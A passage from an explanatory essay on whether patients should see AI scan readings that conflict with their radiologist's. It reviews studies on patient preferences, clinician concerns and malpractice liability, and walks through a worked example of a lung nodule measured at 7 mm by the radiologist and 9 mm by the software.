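| Radiologist 9 mm, AI 7 mm | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist 7 mm, AI 9 mm | 4.01 | 47.9% |

The radiologist lost support only when they advised less testing than the AI did. People also rated that radiologist lower as a provider, at 6.82 out of 10, compared with 7.45 to 7.58 in the other versions. Agreement from the AI didn't raise people's confidence in the radiologist.

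People in Madanay and colleagues' study gave the radiologist more weight than the AI, but many chose the PET-CT when either reading suggested cancer. With only a radiologist's advice to wait, 37% chose the PET-CT. That rose to 52% when only the AI's reading favored the scan, and to 64.5% when only the radiologist's did. These choices support a weaker conclusion than the paper's suggestion that patients may trust AI over the clinician when it finds something more serious.

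Their reactions also depended on how much medical care they generally prefer. The researchers asked whether people lean toward waiting or acting, and toward doing only what is necessary or everything possible. About 40% were "maximizers", who lean toward more treatment, and 19% were "minimizers", who lean toward less. Compared with people in the middle, maximizers agreed more with a radiologist who wanted more testing than the AI did (by 0.82 points) and less with one who wanted less (by 0.47). Minimizers agreed less with the radiologist who wanted more testing (by 0.43). The average score for the radiologist who wanted more testing looks normal because these opposite reactions canceled out.

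Minimizers, who generally prefer less testing, didn't clearly favor the radiologist who wanted less testing than the AI. Madanay and colleagues suggest that minimizers may have considered the AI more accurate and followed it whether it called for more testing or less, or that the mention of cancer may have outweighed their usual caution about tests. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

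The scenario was imaginary, and few of the participants would have qualified for lung screening, which is mainly for people who have smoked heavily. Madanay and colleagues expect people at higher risk to find it even harder to accept a radiologist who plays down a flag. Participants also saw no error rates for the AI or the radiologist, and no explanation of why the two readings differed. The experiment therefore shows only how people react to conflicting results when no doctor explains the conflict.

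*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment in which some patients could use a chatbot before seeing a doctor. Both the patients and their doctors reported that these patients were less likely to follow medical advice. However, the patients had consulted the AI themselves, which is different from reading a hospital's AI output in a report. Following advice less often is also harmful only when the advice is right.

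### What patients ask for

Patients say they want to see both the AI's reading and the doctor's. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, McGhee, Barrett and colleagues (2025) surveyed 226 people who were about to have a CT or MRI scan at a hospital in Alabama. About 91% agreed that they should learn the AI's result, and 90.5% wanted the report to explain why if the doctor disagreed with it. 86.1% wanted both readings whether or not they matched.

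One answer seems to contradict this. When asked how a doctor who disagrees with the AI should proceed, half of the patients chose an option in which the doctor didn't tell them the AI's result. But both listed options kept the result from the patient. The other half chose "Other", the only alternative, and many wrote that they wanted to know. Some of the remaining questions probably pushed people the opposite way by describing doctors who "hide" the AI result, as McGhee and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also didn't count the people who declined to take part, who may care less about AI. The true share who want an explanation may be below nine in ten, but it is probably a large majority.

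Among patients with household incomes under $30,000, 77% agreed that they should learn the AI's result, compared with 95% of middle-income patients. The lower-income group had only 35 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Browning, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, asked the related question of what the hospital should record. They surveyed 130 members of British prostate cancer support groups about AI that helps pathologists read biopsies. All of them wanted some record of the AI's output; 84.6% wanted every detail recorded, while 14.6% thought the pathologist's interpretation of the output was enough. The nine clinicians who answered a parallel survey all favored a full record. Men who join a support group are probably more interested in their records than most patients, and nine clinicians from one hospital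 can't represent the profession.

Only 26% of the men wanted to decide whether the pathologist used AI. They were mostly happy to leave the choice of tool to the expert, as long as its output stayed on file. If a second pathologist had looked at the biopsy, 84% wanted to know whether that pathologist agreed with the diagnosis. Patients may want to know when there is doubt about their diagnosis, whatever the source. Pathologists don't have to report an informal chat with a colleague, so a hospital that reports every conflict with software holds software to a stricter standard than colleagues. A practical reason for this is that software can store a result for every scan, while colleagues rarely write down a passing opinion.

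### Why clinicians leave it out

Clinicians' main worry is false alarms. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, several physicians feared that showing patients conflicting results would make them anxious, weaken their trust in the doctor's judgment and lead to unnecessary procedures. One radiologist expected AI to detect nearly every cancer but also to flag much that isn't cancer. Another complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Patients in the study hoped AI would help most with complex cases, where the physicians trusted it least.

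Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich. Several warned against sending AI results to patients before a radiologist has reviewed them. The radiologists disagreed about whether to tell patients that AI was used. Ten thought patients should be informed and able to consent, while five saw no need to mention it once a radiologist had checked the result.

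The false-alarm argument is weaker the more often rejected flags turn out to be right. Suppose software reads 1,000 screening scans, 10 of which show cancer. It flags 9 of the cancers and 99 harmless nodules. The radiologist accepts 18 of these flags and rejects 90, one of which is a cancer. If all 90 patients saw the conflicting readings and reacted like the people in the experiment, about 14 more of them would choose a PET-CT. On average, it would take 90 extra tests to find one cancer this way, and the repeat scan might have caught it anyway. If five of the rejected flags had been cancers, it would take only 18 tests to find each one. A hospital can count its own rejected flags and check what happened to those patients.

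Doctors may also lose some respect by mentioning AI at all. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathic when they learned that the physician used AI, even if only for administration. The differences were small, and the lung-scan experiment found no such effect when the AI and the radiologist agreed.

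### The fear of being sued

A radiologist who rejects a correct AI flag may face a lawsuit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a 2025 study in which Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The share of jurors who sided with the patient was 56% when the description didn't mention AI, half when AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when AI had found it.

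Jurors were more lenient when told about the software's mistakes. In the version where the software and the clinician both missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when jurors learned how often the software wrongly gives the all-clear.

Jurors' judgments also depended on whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's flag. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI had again found a bleed that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan once, with the flag already there. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan before seeing the flag and again afterwards. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study can't predict real verdicts.

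In both brain-bleed experiments the radiologist was wrong, as is typical in real lawsuits. Patients don't sue when a radiologist correctly rejects an AI's flag, so juries mostly see cases where the AI was right. Baird, a co-author of both studies, argues that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, which leads to extra tests that cause patients anxiety and discomfort. Always following the AI doesn't protect radiologists either. Participants in *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI* thought that radiologists who reach a wrong conclusion because of the AI shouldn't be able to use it as an excuse.

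Neither mock-jury study tested whether telling the patient about the flag changes the verdict. Leaving the flag out of the report offers little legal protection, because the software may have stored it and the patient can probably obtain it. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports that some Canadian physicians were unsure whether they had to hand over drafts kept outside the medical record. A written reason for rejecting a flag, dated before anyone knew the outcome, would probably look better in court than no explanation. It would also give the patient a chance to ask for the test.

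### Four policies for the same scan

Suppose Helen, a 63-year-old former smoker, has the scan from the experiment. Her radiologist measures the nodule at 7 mm and the software measures it at 9 mm. The usual cut-off between the two categories is 8 mm, so a small difference in where they place the nodule's edge changes the advice. The hospital could adopt any of four policies.

| Policy | What Helen sees | What she may do |
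|---|---|---|
| Show nothing | The radiologist's reading: 7 mm, repeat the scan in six months | Wait, as 63% did in the experiment |
| Show both | Both measurements, both cancer risks and both recommendations | Choose between them; 48% waited |
| Show both with the radiologist's reason | The same, plus why the radiologist rejected the higher figure | Unknown, because the experiment didn't test this |
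| Show on request | The radiologist's reading and a line offering the software's result | Probably never ask |

**Showing nothing** leads to the fewest extra tests and works well if the radiologist is right. But the software's estimate of Helen's cancer risk is several times the radiologist's, and most people in her position would want to know about a credible second reading that differs so much. If the nodule turns out to be cancer, she may learn from her records that the hospital had a warning and didn't mention it. A hospital that considers the flags too unreliable to mention to patients should reconsider whether to show them to its radiologists.

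**Showing both** is more open, but it leaves Helen to settle a dispute she can't judge. Madanay and colleagues note that two recommendations can burden patients and weaken the clinician's role, but that giving only one may be paternalistic if both are medically reasonable. Two results shown without explanation also look equally reliable, even if the software is wrong far more often.

**Adding the radiologist's reason** addresses most of these problems. It seems worth including in that reason whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's flag. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), 570 people in Germany imagined eye examinations. They rated their trust in the decision at 4.87 out of 7 when the doctor considered the software's suggested diagnosis together with the images, and at 5.35 when the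 doctor formed a judgment first, about the same as with no AI (5.17). The scenarios didn't reveal whether the software agreed with the doctor, and most participants were young women, so the result may not carry over to Helen. But it fits the mock jurors' greater leniency toward a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the flag.

The drawback is the radiologist's time. In the example of 1,000 scans, 90 patients would need an explanation.

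**Showing the result on request** suits patients like the man who didn't care which tools his plumber used. It works only if patients know they can ask. The offer also has to appear on every report, because an offer made only when the AI and the clinician disagree would reveal the disagreement. Most patients may skip it, as many app users skip optional pages, and Helen could miss the one result that would have changed her decision.

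Clinicians should probably give patients both readings and explain why they differ whenever the disagreement would change what happens next, and show the software's result on request in other cases. If the software marks a scar that hasn't changed in ten years, the plan stays the same and a line on the report is enough. Patients who don't want to hear about such conflicts should be able to opt out in advance. The flag should stay off the portal until a radiologist has reviewed it. When a measurement is this close to a cut-off, a second radiologist should measure the nodule too.

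Helen's radiologist does this and writes:

> You have a small nodule in your left lung. I measured it at 7 mm before looking at the software's result, which was 9 mm. When I checked again, I saw that the software had included a blood vessel that touches the nodule. A colleague also measured 7 mm. I think the chance of cancer is 1–2%, and I recommend another scan in six months. The software's figure would mean a 5–15% chance and more tests now. Our radiologists have overruled 400 flags like this one, and 5 of those patients were diagnosed with cancer within two years. You can call me if you would like to discuss doing something sooner.

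If the readings were reversed, the radiologist should still explain the difference, because a minimizer who saw "7 mm" from the software might use it as a reason to skip the PET-CT.

When Helen calls, her doctor asks whether she usually prefers to wait or to act. She prefers to act, and six months sounds too long to her. The doctor explains that a PET-CT often can't tell whether a nodule this small is cancer, and offers to repeat the ordinary scan in three months instead. Helen takes that option, which the people in the experiment didn't have.
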